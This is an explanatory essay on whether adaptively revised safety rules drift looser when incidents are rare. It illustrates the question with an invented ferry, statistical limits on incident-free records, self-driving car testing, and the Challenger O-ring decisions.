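# Do adaptive safety rules loosen over time under commercial pressure?

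## Adaptive rules, and when loosening counts as drift

An adaptive rule is one that its makers plan to revise in response to what they observe. American agencies have written such rules for air pollution, aircraft and medicines, and since 2023 several AI companies have written them for their own models. The usual reason is that whoever writes a safety rule for something new has to guess how dangerous it is, how well the precaution works and what the precaution will cost, and some of those guesses will be wrong. Another reason is that technology often changes faster than laws and regulators can, which *Radical Optionality*, a work on AI policy, describes as the "pacing problem". A fixed rule would keep the early guesses in force, so the makers of an adaptive rule plan a review at which they may keep, loosen or tighten it.

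That openness has a possible drawback. Where accidents are rare and the benefits of the regulated activity are plain every day, regulators reviewing a rule might loosen it far more often than they tighten it, however large the danger is. A count of loosenings alone proves little about whether this happens, because regulators sometimes loosen a rule for excellent reasons.

### The loop, with an invented ferry

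Suppose a harbour authority oversees one ferry. Nobody knows how the ferry handles in rough water, so the authority forbids it to sail when waves at the harbour mouth are higher than 2 metres (the constraint). Over the year, a clerk logs wave heights, sailings, cancellations and anything that goes wrong (the observation). In January, the board reads the log (the review) and sets the limit for the coming year (the revision). The loop then starts again under the new limit.

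The log can record both incidents and near misses. An incident is a visible harm of the kind the rule exists to prevent, such as a capsize. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as a lorry breaking loose on the car deck and making the ship list before the crew get it upright again. If the clerk records only incidents, the board will receive an empty log in most years. The limit also restricts what anyone can find out, because if the ferry never sails in waves above 2 metres, nobody learns how it handles waves of 2.5 metres.

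Suppose the first log shows forty cancelled sailings and no injuries, and the board raises the limit to 2.5 metres. That would be sensible if engineers had tested a model of the hull in a wave tank and found it steady in 4-metre waves. But if the board had only the log and complaints about the cancellations, it would know how much disruption the limit caused and almost nothing about whether it had prevented injuries.

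### From planned adaptation to adaptive AI governance

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, called the practice planned adaptation and defined it strictly. A programme qualified only if it had a prior commitment to re-examine an existing policy from scratch and made a systematic effort to collect new facts for that review. In the United States, they found many promises to review rules but few actual reviews. Five of the 32 federal initiatives they assembled met the definition. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the agency had carried out the plan and changed anything of substance. Other agencies changed rules without gathering new information, or gathered information and left the rules unchanged. The highway safety agency, for instance, published a series of studies on how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of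 no case where those studies were used to adjust the rules. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, similarly find that progress has been slow, although every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules.

The five remaining cases were the standards for air pollutants, the regulation of air safety, drug safety, and two sets of nutrition standards. In each, McCray and colleagues saw a deliberate separation between assessing the evidence and deciding whether to change the rule. For air pollution, outside scientists vet a summary of the research before policy officials at the Environmental Protection Agency consider a new standard. For aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975,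 after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners had failed in flight and critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation agency and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations. Outsiders imposed these arrangements on the agencies, which were understandably reluctant because a firm may ask why it should comply with a rule that could soon soften, and an agency that reverses itself looks weak.

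A 2016 conference then extended the idea to autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine (IRGC, *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report*, 2018). *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends it as the default for emerging technologies in general, because regulators start out knowing little and the technology keeps changing.

Much of the demand in AI is for rules that can be updated quickly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends that regulators who control computing power review their thresholds at least once a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested from Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, calls for mechanisms to replace a threshold's metric as well as its value. In *Agile AI governance*, Banifatemi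 and Yee Amezaga propose moving from periodic review to continuous adjustment. (Banifatemi is an executive at Cognizant, and the article uses the company's monitoring platform as an example.) *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds the other half of McCray's definition, calling for "evidence-seeking" policy in which regulators continually gather information about AI systems' capabilities and effects.

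Faster reviews help when rules fall behind the technology, but they also create more opportunities to loosen those rules. A review timetable does not determine whether revisions will make the rules stricter or looser.

### Stringency in text, enforcement and protection

Stringency is how much a rule demands in its text, in its enforcement, or in the protection it gives. The text of the ferry rule sets a 2-metre limit. Its enforcement depends on whether the harbour master reads the wave buoy each morning or takes the captain's word. The protection it gives depends on the ship. If the company adds an upper deck that makes the ferry top-heavy, the same limit leaves passengers in more danger. Loosening is a fall in stringency in any of these senses, and tightening is a rise. A rule can tighten in one sense and loosen in another, as when a board lowers the limit and then stops checking the buoy.

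Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, made much the same point about American social policy. Hacker thought that scholars who concluded the welfare state was holding up had focused too narrowly on formal programmes, where they saw few fundamental cuts. Protection against a risk can shrink because legislators change the rules on eligibility and benefits, because administrators apply the same rules differently, or because the risks grow while the rules stay the same. Hacker called the last of these "policy drift".

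His main example is a 1974 federal law on workplace benefits. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer financed them directly, and corporations rushed to set up such plans. When states later tried to help the growing number of people without insurance, the exemption hindered them. Employers didn't have to win a vote for less protection, because they needed only to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they managed fairly easily. Hacker accepts that policy drift may be inadvertent, but argues that much of it happens because people deliberately block updates.

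Some AI rules apply stricter duties to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that regulators may have to lower such thresholds over time because algorithms become more efficient. If a threshold stays the same, developers can build increasingly capable models without reaching it. The paper also notes that other developments, such as better knowledge of which models are risky, could justify raising or lowering the threshold.

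A decision to keep a rule unchanged can reduce the protection it gives. If engineers tell the harbour board in January that the new deck has made the ship less stable, and the board keeps the limit at 2 metres, it has accepted less protection.

### A test for drift

Used alone, "drift" here means repeated loosening that the evidence available at each review did not justify, which is a narrower idea than Hacker's. The test is whether the evidence at the time supported the change, and whether equally strong evidence for tightening would have led to tightening.

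The words "at the time" exclude hindsight. A board that relied on a careful tank test made a justified decision even if the ferry later capsizes for a reason nobody foresaw. Ten years without an accident don't justify a decision the board made without evidence. The second question addresses a subtler fault. Suppose a board raises the limit after one tank test, but asks for three more studies when another test of the same quality shows the hull to be unstable. Each decision might look defensible alone, but together they push the limit upwards whatever the tests show.

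Answering the second question always takes some judgement, because nobody can rerun a board meeting. That judgement can draw on evidence such as criteria the board published in advance, or the standard of proof it required before it last tightened the rules. The test allows some difference between the evidence a board requires for loosening and for tightening. A board that requires stronger evidence for loosening, because a mistake could drown people, easily passes.

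A loosening that passes both parts is justified learning. One unjustified loosening is a mistake, and only a run of them counts as drift. Regulatory capture is a different charge. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They had reason to be strict, since New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reports that they found most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to show causation.

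Drift requires no such intent. A conscientious board that nobody has lobbied could still find an empty record reassuring. Capture does not always loosen rules, since incumbents sometimes want strict rules that keep rivals out. But Moss and Carpenter think that corrosive capture, in which industry pushes to reduce regulation, is probably much more common now. Proving capture also requires an account of the public interest, which Carpenter admits in ProMarket is hard to define, while testing for drift requires only an account of the evidence.

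A government may also deregulate openly by announcing that it wants lighter rules. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush gave federal agencies 90 days to "weed out unnecessary and burdensome" regulations. A review that looks only for rules to loosen would fail the second part of the test, but its purpose was clear to everyone. The dispute over revising the European Union's AI Act has been similarly public. Critics warned against weakening the law in response to American pressure, and The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) treats the episode as ordinary political give-and-take. Drift is harder for voters to argue with than a declared change of priorities, because reviewers describe each step as a lesson from experience.

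### The drift argument in five premises

The case for expecting drift goes like this:

1. The rule responds to observation.
2. Harm is rare or delayed, so most reviews find none.
3. Reviewers take that absence as a reason to relax the rule.
4. Organised parties feel the costs of the constraint constantly.
5. Tightening waits for visible harm.

In the ferry example, the five work together. Every January the company can total its lost sailings, but it has no record of the drownings that the limit prevented. In a quiet year the limit goes up or stays the same, and it comes down only after an accident.

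Suppose each quiet review has an even chance of raising the limit by one notch, and each review after an incident lowers it by ten. These effects balance when about one review period in 21 has an incident. If incidents are rarer than that, the limit tends to rise, which makes incidents more likely, until they are frequent enough to stop the rise. If the board tightens by only one notch after an incident, the effects balance at one review period in three. The numbers are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. When all five premises hold, the rule settles at whatever level produces enough incidents to keep it from loosening further. This is bad for a ferry and much worse for a hazard whose first incident could be a catastrophe.

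This explains only why rules loosen. The loosening counts as drift only if reviewers also treat the absence of harm as stronger evidence than it is. A long record without harm does sometimes justify a looser rule, and how long that record must be is a statistical question.

Each premise could be false. If revisions follow elections or court orders regardless of what reviewers find, then the rule does not respond to observation as the argument requires. McCray and colleagues give some reason for this doubt, noting that the EPA began several of its air-quality reviews only after lawsuits forced it to.

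The premise that most reviews find no harm does not hold where harm is frequent and quick to appear. Good records of near misses would weaken the argument's next step, because reviewers would have evidence to consider even when they found no harm. The aviation safety board already studies near misses for this reason.

If reviewers repeatedly saw no harm and still kept the rule as strict as before, or loosened it only after a test showed that doing so was safe, that would be strong evidence against the claim that reviewers relax when they see no harm.

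The premise about organised parties would be false if regulated firms defended the constraint, or if its beneficiaries pushed just as steadily to keep it. McCray and colleagues speculate that firms may prefer even a poor rule to one that keeps changing, which would reduce the pressure to loosen it. But they also suspect that public-interest groups avoid reopening old rules because they fear losing repeated contests with those firms, and that would increase the pressure.

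Some rules have tightened before any visible disaster, which refutes the last premise. The EPA's early standard for airborne particles dealt with visible black smoke. Studies later tied ill health most strongly to smaller particles, and the agency shifted the standard first to particles under 10 micrometres across and then to those under 2.5. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews, support that few rules receive.

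The AI Act is another example. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) recounts how European negotiators added duties for general-purpose models that the 2021 proposal had lacked. They were responding to a striking new capability rather than a disaster, though they were amending a draft, which is easier than reopening a law in force.

The DC-10 cargo doors and the painkiller Vioxx fit the premise that rules tighten only after visible harm. Vioxx's side effects made headlines before reformers turned to how American regulators monitor drugs after approval. The earlier counterexamples show that the premise isn't always true, but it may still hold for most rules most of the time. Together with the other four premises, that weaker version would be enough to tilt reviews towards loosening.

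## What a record without incidents can justify

Whether years without incidents justify a looser rule depends on how many years there were, what else the board knew, and what would happen if the board were wrong. For rare harms, the incident-free period usually has to be far longer than anyone can wait.

### The rule of three

Suppose the ferry has the same chance p of an incident every year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of one quiet year is 1 − p, so the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The board doesn't know p, but it can ask how large p could be before n quiet years would look like a fluke. By convention, statisticians often set that line at a 5% chance. The largest p that the record leaves open then solves

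(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So p is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

For ten years without an incident, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26% on the yearly risk. (The shortcut gives 30%, because ten years is too few for a good approximation.) A ferry with a 26% chance of an incident each year would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of going ten years without one. The board therefore can't use the log to rule out a risk that high, though it shouldn't treat 26% as an estimate of the risk. To show with the same 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% a year, it would need 299 years without an incident.

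The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other levels, which replaces the 3 with about 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

Drug researchers face the same problem when a trial records no cases of a side effect they were worried about. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug-safety staff now apply it because regulators require them to. The article also warns that treating the upper limit as an estimate can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of a trial with no recorded harm should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The harbour board should ask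 the same about its clerk, because ten empty pages are little evidence of safety if the captain never had to report anything.

### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, their developers would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

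That is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers and the developers wanted to estimate it to within 20%, they would need about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Safer cars have fewer crashes to count, so their safety is harder to measure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by driving alone. They called for other testing methods and for adaptive regulations that evolve with the technology.

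A decade later, Waymo has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's figure. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which Waymo reports is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths. The distance is more than enough to measure more common harms. The cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a difference of 55 crashes. Kalra and Paddock had expected something like this. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can reveal a good deal about injuries.

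The number of incident-free years needed also depends on the confidence level required. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 69 years without an incident would be enough to show that the ferry's annual risk is below 1%.

### What the board believed beforehand

Unlike the rule of three, a Bayesian calculation includes what the board knew before it read the log. It starts from a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible levels of risk, and adjusts them after each year without an incident.

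The oldest version, due to Laplace, starts by treating every value of p, the yearly chance of an incident, from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n years without an incident, the chance of one in the next year is then 1/(n + 2), or about 8% after ten years. This is an odd starting assumption for a harbour board, because it implies that the board expected a 50% chance of an incident in the ferry's first year.

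A more realistic board might think that the hull either is sound, with a risk of 0.1% a year, or has a hidden flaw that raises the risk to 10%. Ten quiet years are 99% likely if the hull is sound and 35% likely if it is flawed, a ratio of almost three to one. A board that began 90% confident that the hull was sound should now put the chance of a flaw at about 4%. One that began 90% confident that the hull was flawed should now put it at 76%. After a hundred quiet years, both boards would put it below 0.1%. After only ten, the company and its critics can both read the log correctly and still disagree widely about whether the hull is flawed.

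So the argument is now about the prior, and few people can defend a complete one. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for this problem. Bishop and colleagues (2011) and Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) helped develop it for safety-critical software, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018). An assessor states only what they can justify, such as "I am 90% confident that the annual risk is no higher than 0.1%". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that least supports the claim the assessor wants to make.

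Suppose the claim is that the ferry's risk is below 1%. When there have been no failures, the worst prior places 90% of the probability at exactly 0.1%, the highest risk consistent with the statement, and the other 10% at just over 1%, where an unsafe ferry is hardest to tell from a safe one. The odds that the claim is true start at 9 to 1, and each quiet year multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. After ten quiet years, the board's confidence rises from 90% to 90.8%. Reaching 95% would take 83 quiet years, or 569 for a board that started with only 10% confidence.

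*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the same method to Kalra and Paddock's question. In its example, a company aims to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers and wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars are at least as safe as those drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the company has hit its target needs to see 69 million miles without a death, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

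A company can have good reason to be confident that a system is safe before the system has an operating record. Zhao and colleagues suggest backing up the machine-learning software with a simpler safety system that engineers can check by conventional means. For the ferry, a good wave-tank test could be stronger evidence of safety than decades of log entries.

Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one question isn't the worst for another, so even a cautious assessor who uses the wrong one will err towards optimism. Boards often want to know whether the coming years will be free of incidents. Salako (2025) derives worst-case answers to that question for software in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

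### When next year is not like the log

All these calculations assume that the ferry will face the same risk next year as it did in the years the log covers. Relaxing the rule breaks that assumption, because the log covers only sailings in waves of up to 2 metres. Even 299 years without an incident would put no upper bound on the risk in higher waves.

The quiet years may be due to the limit, or the limit may have made no difference. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a safety monitor that can brake a self-driving car. If the car brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't show that it needed to brake. Investigators have to use data recorded before the monitor stepped in to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They can, for example, simulate a drive without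 the monitor and then replay it with the monitor on. The result depends on the simulation, so it may not be definitive. The harbour board could still ask engineers to work out what would have happened if the ferry had sailed on each of the forty days it stayed in port. That would tell the board more about the limit than another forty cancellations would.

Exposure may also have grown, so a record that looked long when the board measured it in years may be short compared with the number of crossings the company now plans. Suppose the ferry made 100 crossings a year for ten years without an incident. By the rule of three, the risk is below about 0.3% per crossing. If the company schedules 1,000 crossings for next year, as many as in the previous ten years combined, a risk of 0.3% per crossing would mean a 95% chance of at least one incident that year.

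Growth in use can also make a steady hazard look like a worsening one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared the number of self-driving incidents with the number per million miles driven. The two trends diverged, which suggests that the count reflected wider use rather than rising risk. However, neither trend was statistically significant, and the mileage covered only California, while some incidents happened elsewhere.

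Finally, the hazard itself may have changed. A new engine, a different captain or stormier winters would all make the old log less relevant, and assessors often respond by either keeping the whole record or discarding it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes how to give the record partial weight instead. In its example, a self-driving car has operated safely in winter and now has to operate in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure count as only about 120 summer ones. The ferry's old log would count for even less in stormier winters, since nobody believes that higher waves are no more dangerous than lower ones.

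Small doubts about a change can greatly increase the evidence needed to support a safety claim. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and then receives a software update. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, supporting the same claim takes about 19 million more miles. If the assessor is 80% sure, it takes about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the assessor had independent reasons to trust the old version but has only a comparison to go on for the new one.

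In its published results, Waymo mostly pools the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them up would weaken the statistics. That is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far. Pooled results can't show that the next version is safe, and Waymo relies on separate checks before each release for that.

The years in a log may not be independent, either. If the ferry's ten quiet years were also ten unusually calm ones, the board has something closer to one observation than to ten. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, under some prior beliefs, an assessor who suspects that test runs are linked should eventually become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate.

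### An illustration: one step looser after every quiet year

A simple model illustrates what can happen when a board ignores all this, though it doesn't describe any real regulator. The ferry's annual chance of an incident starts at 0.1%. After each year without an incident, the board loosens the limit by one step, which doubles the risk.

| Year | Risk during the year | Chance that every year so far has been quiet |
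|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 96.9% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 93.8% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 87.8% |
| 8 | 12.8% | 76.6% |
| 9 | 25.6% | 57.0% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 27.8% |

The chance of seven years without an incident is about 88%. By then the annual risk is 12.8%, which is 128 times its starting level and slightly more than the sum of the previous seven years' risks. The log does not show this increase. Even if the risk had been constant, seven years without an incident would rule out only annual risks above about 35%.

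Now let the board tighten the rule by m steps after each incident. If the current risk is p, the board loosens by one step with probability 1 − p and tightens by m steps with probability p. The two effects balance when

1 − p = m × p, or p = 1/(1 + m)

The rule tends to loosen when the yearly risk of an incident is below the balance point and tighten when it is above. If an incident tightens the rule by as much as one quiet year loosens it (m = 1), the risk settles near 50% a year. It settles near 10% if an incident reverses nine loosening steps, and near 1% if it reverses 99. If the board loosens the rule after only a fraction q of quiet years, the balance point becomes q/(q + m), which gives the earlier figures of one review period in 21 and one in three.

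In the formula, the incident rate depends only on how the board reacts, not on the ferry's original risk. A sturdy ship and a flimsy one would end up with incidents equally often, but the sturdy one would be sailing in bigger waves.

These are long-run averages, and the risk in a given year can be well above or below them. If each loosening step doubles the risk, tightening by nine steps divides it by 512, and then it starts to climb again. Smaller steps would keep the risk closer to the balance point.

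Psychologists use the same arithmetic on purpose. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, proposed it for experiments such as measuring the faintest sound a listener can detect. The experimenter lowers the signal by one step after each correct answer and raises it by three after each wrong one. The signal settles where the listener is right 75% of the time and wrong 25%, or 1/(1 + 3). In some of these tests, guessing gives the right answer half the time, so 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The older method, which used equal steps, couldn't find that point. The procedure needs a steady supply of wrong answers, which are harmless in these experiments. A regulator who relaxes a rule until something goes wrong is following the same procedure, but the wrong answers are incidents that can harm passengers.

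A large m has a good statistical basis. The board described earlier was choosing between a sound hull, with a 0.1% chance of an incident each year, and a flawed one, with a 10% chance. A quiet year shifts the odds towards a sound hull by a factor of 1.11, and an incident shifts them the other way by a factor of 100, so one incident cancels about 44 quiet years. A board that tightens by only one step after an incident is treating it as no stronger evidence than a single quiet year.

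The model assumes that the board sees every incident, that it has no evidence except the log, and that tightening works immediately. It also assumes that the board can always tighten by as many steps as it needs. If the strictest possible limit is only five steps away, the board can't tighten by 99, and incidents will be more frequent than the formula predicts. The model doesn't apply to a board that refuses to loosen without a tank test. Nobody in the model lobbies or misjudges the odds, and if people were too optimistic about quiet periods, the climb would be faster.

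### If the first incident cannot be undone

The balance point is an average over many incidents, so it is meaningful only if many incidents can happen. If the first incident sinks the ferry with everyone aboard, the board never gets to tighten the limit, and it makes no difference whether m would have been 1 or 99. On the path in the table, an incident is certain by the eleventh year. If the board had kept the original limit, the ferry would have had about a 90% chance of going a century without one.

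Even a steady 1% annual risk of an incident adds up to a 63% chance of at least one in a century. If the first incident would be irreversible, the board has to limit in advance the total risk over all the years it expects the service to run.

A death cannot be undone, but after a fatal crash a regulator can still take the cars off the road, find the fault and tighten the rules. The model fails completely only when the harm makes it impossible to correct the rule, or is so large that no later correction could make up for it.

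### When relaxing is sensible

Many harms aren't like that, and for them a board that waits for 299 years without an incident wastes time and money. Suppose the 2-metre limit costs passengers and the company £400,000 a year in cancelled sailings, and the worst that could happen under a looser limit is £1 million of damage to a car deck, with nobody hurt. If the engineers' best guess is that the looser limit would add 5 percentage points to the annual risk of that damage, the expected cost is £50,000 a year and the saving is £400,000. The board should raise the limit, since the change would only break even if the added risk were 40 points.

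Trying the looser limit would also produce evidence that the old limit couldn't provide. After six years without damage under the new limit, the board could say with 95% confidence that the annual risk was below the break-even point. If the deck were damaged, it would cost £1 million, but the board would have learned something about the risk and could lower the limit again.

Safety rules can sometimes lead to deaths as well as prevent them. Kalra and Paddock estimate that roughly 32,000 people die on American roads each year, so a rule that keeps safer cars off the road could lead to deaths those cars would have prevented. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that self-driving cars might improve faster, and so save more lives overall, if regulators allowed them on the road early. It also notes that a crash by a car that wasn't ready could provoke a backlash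 strong enough to stop the industry.

Regulators can also relax rules in stages that match the evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could justify certifying a new aircraft. Flight tests can't show that a whole fleet will fly for decades without a failure, but they may give enough confidence for the first six months and the few aircraft in service by then. If those months pass without a failure, they help justify the next six months with a larger fleet. Salako and Muhammad report that Bishop and colleagues have worked out a formal version for self-driving cars, which limits the risk early on and expands the service as the safe record grows. This looks much like the board that loosens after every quiet year, but the regulator calculates each stage from the evidence so far and starts with reasons for confidence beyond the record itself.

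The same calculation gives a different answer when the harm is a sinking. If the board values the loss of the ship and everyone on it at £1 billion, raising the limit to save £400,000 a year is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.04 percentage points to the annual risk of a sinking. The ferry would have to sail under the looser limit for about 7,500 years without a sinking to show that the risk was that low, so the board would need evidence from wave-tank tests instead.

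## How organisations come to accept departures from their own rules

Ten quiet years are statistically weak evidence of safety, but case studies and experiments suggest that people often treat them as strong evidence, and can relax even when the log contains many warnings. The best-documented case is NASA, the American space agency, in the years before it lost the space shuttle Challenger. On 28 January 1986, hot gas burned through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, and all seven people aboard died. Engineers had been finding heat damage in the booster joints since 1981, and officials had repeatedly accepted it before launches.

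### The O-rings before Challenger

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint between segments, with the second ring as a backup for the first. Similar rings sealed the joint at the nozzle. NASA and Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected a layer of putty to keep hot gas away from the rings, so they originally considered any damage to the rings abnormal.

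The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced how that standard changed. In a 1977 ground test, pressure made the joint open where the designers had expected it to close, so the backup ring could lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Thiokol didn't believe the opening would cause significant problems, and the design stayed. After the shuttle began to fly, inspectors found damage in the boosters that NASA recovered.

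| Flight | What inspectors found | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | They did not raise it at the review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded two primary rings | They accepted some erosion, because an analysis put the maximum at 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
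| January 1985 | Soot had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | They called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring at the nozzle had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 inches | They imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

Meanwhile, officials had begun to doubt the backup ring. NASA required most shuttle systems to be fail-safe, meaning the crew could still get home if one part failed. In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the joint might not meet this requirement and reclassified it as a single point of failure. This tightened the rules on paper, but NASA headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two managers told the Commission that headquarters did this so that the shuttle could fly, while the official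 who signed the waiver denied any connection. Many managers still trusted the backup. In February 1985, the top-level launch review accepted the damage partly because of "redundancy", although NASA had recorded two years earlier that it couldn't count on the joint having any.

The hazard was changing too. Before each flight, technicians checked the rings by pumping air between them, and NASA raised the air pressure because at low pressure the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing. The higher pressure left more holes in the putty, which let hot gas through. The share of flights with damage at the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase and to 88% after the second. NASA and Thiokol knew that the check could make holes in the putty but judged that a reliable check was worth the risk.

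By the test for drift, the 1984 decision had some support from an analysis and a laboratory result, although the gap between the worst erosion predicted and the worst erosion tested was only about 5%. The decision after April 1985 is much harder to defend, because a ring had lost almost twice the predicted maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, that the failed prediction for the nozzle joint should have made the prediction for the other joints suspect. Mulloy answered that the nozzle ring had never been capable of sealing, and that a leak check at higher pressure would have revealed this. The same damage alarmed Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, who warned in a memo that July that if it happened in a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held.

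Mulloy waived the constraint six times in a row. This fails the second part of the test, because damage within the predicted limits had been a reason to keep flying, yet flights continued when damage far exceeded those limits.

### Why it looked reasonable from inside

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the name "normalisation of deviance" to the process by which departures from a norm become an ordinary part of an organisation's work. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, with popularising the term. Vaughan told Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that NASA's engineers "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

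In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why engineers did not recognise the warnings. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and engineers concluded they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. The January 1985 damage, for example, came after what Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the damage was so frequent that it seemed to show the machine was working as predicted.

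The physicist Richard Feynman, who also sat on the Commission, was less forgiving. He called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette", in which NASA lowered its standards a little because it had got away with it last time. Vaughan, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, rejects this, arguing that engineering analysis and the successful flights had together convinced people that it was safe to fly. The records fit Vaughan's account well for 1984, but Feynman's seems closer after April 1985, when the main prediction had failed and the flights continued. If Vaughan is even partly right, though, an organisation can drift while its staff are sincere and follow every procedure, so honest reviewers are not enough to prevent it.

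Vaughan also points to pressure from the launch schedule, and to what she calls structural secrecy. Senior reviewers depended on project teams for information, and each level passed up a shorter version. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing on the rings mentioned cold weather as a concern, but the one-page version that reached the top-level review left this out. Schedule pressure can't be the whole explanation, though. NASA always stopped flying to repair faults that it saw as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but put the schedule first when the evidence was ambiguous.

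This case goes further than the ferry example, where the board relaxes because its log is empty. NASA recorded damage on most of the later flights. Even reviewers with a record of near misses can read each one as proof that the system has a safety margin.

### Moving towards an edge nobody can see

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general explanation in a 1997 article. He pictured work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organisation goes broke if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do the job to avoid exhaustion. Both tend to move work closer to the accident boundary, the only one people can't feel as they approach. Having several layers of protection makes this worse, because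 someone who breaches one layer usually sees no effect.

One of Rasmussen's examples was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. The people who designed the ship, planned its timetable and loaded its cargo had each made choices that suited their own work, and none of them could see how those choices combined.

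In Rasmussen's model, safety can erode without anyone holding a review or misreading a quiet year, so the model predicts erosion under fixed rules as well as adaptive ones. Rasmussen wanted organisations to make the edge of safe operation visible and teach people to cope near it. The model's weakness as a theory is that it has no measure of how far an organisation is from that edge. If an organisation goes thirty years without an accident, a supporter of the model can always reply that it hasn't reached the edge yet.

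Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes a case in which the written rule never changed. In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Standing orders barred all aircraft from the area until fighters had searched it. The helicopter crews had long been flying in before the search, because their work required it and nothing had gone wrong. The fighter pilots relied on the written order and expected no friendly aircraft ahead of them. Snook calls this slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift".

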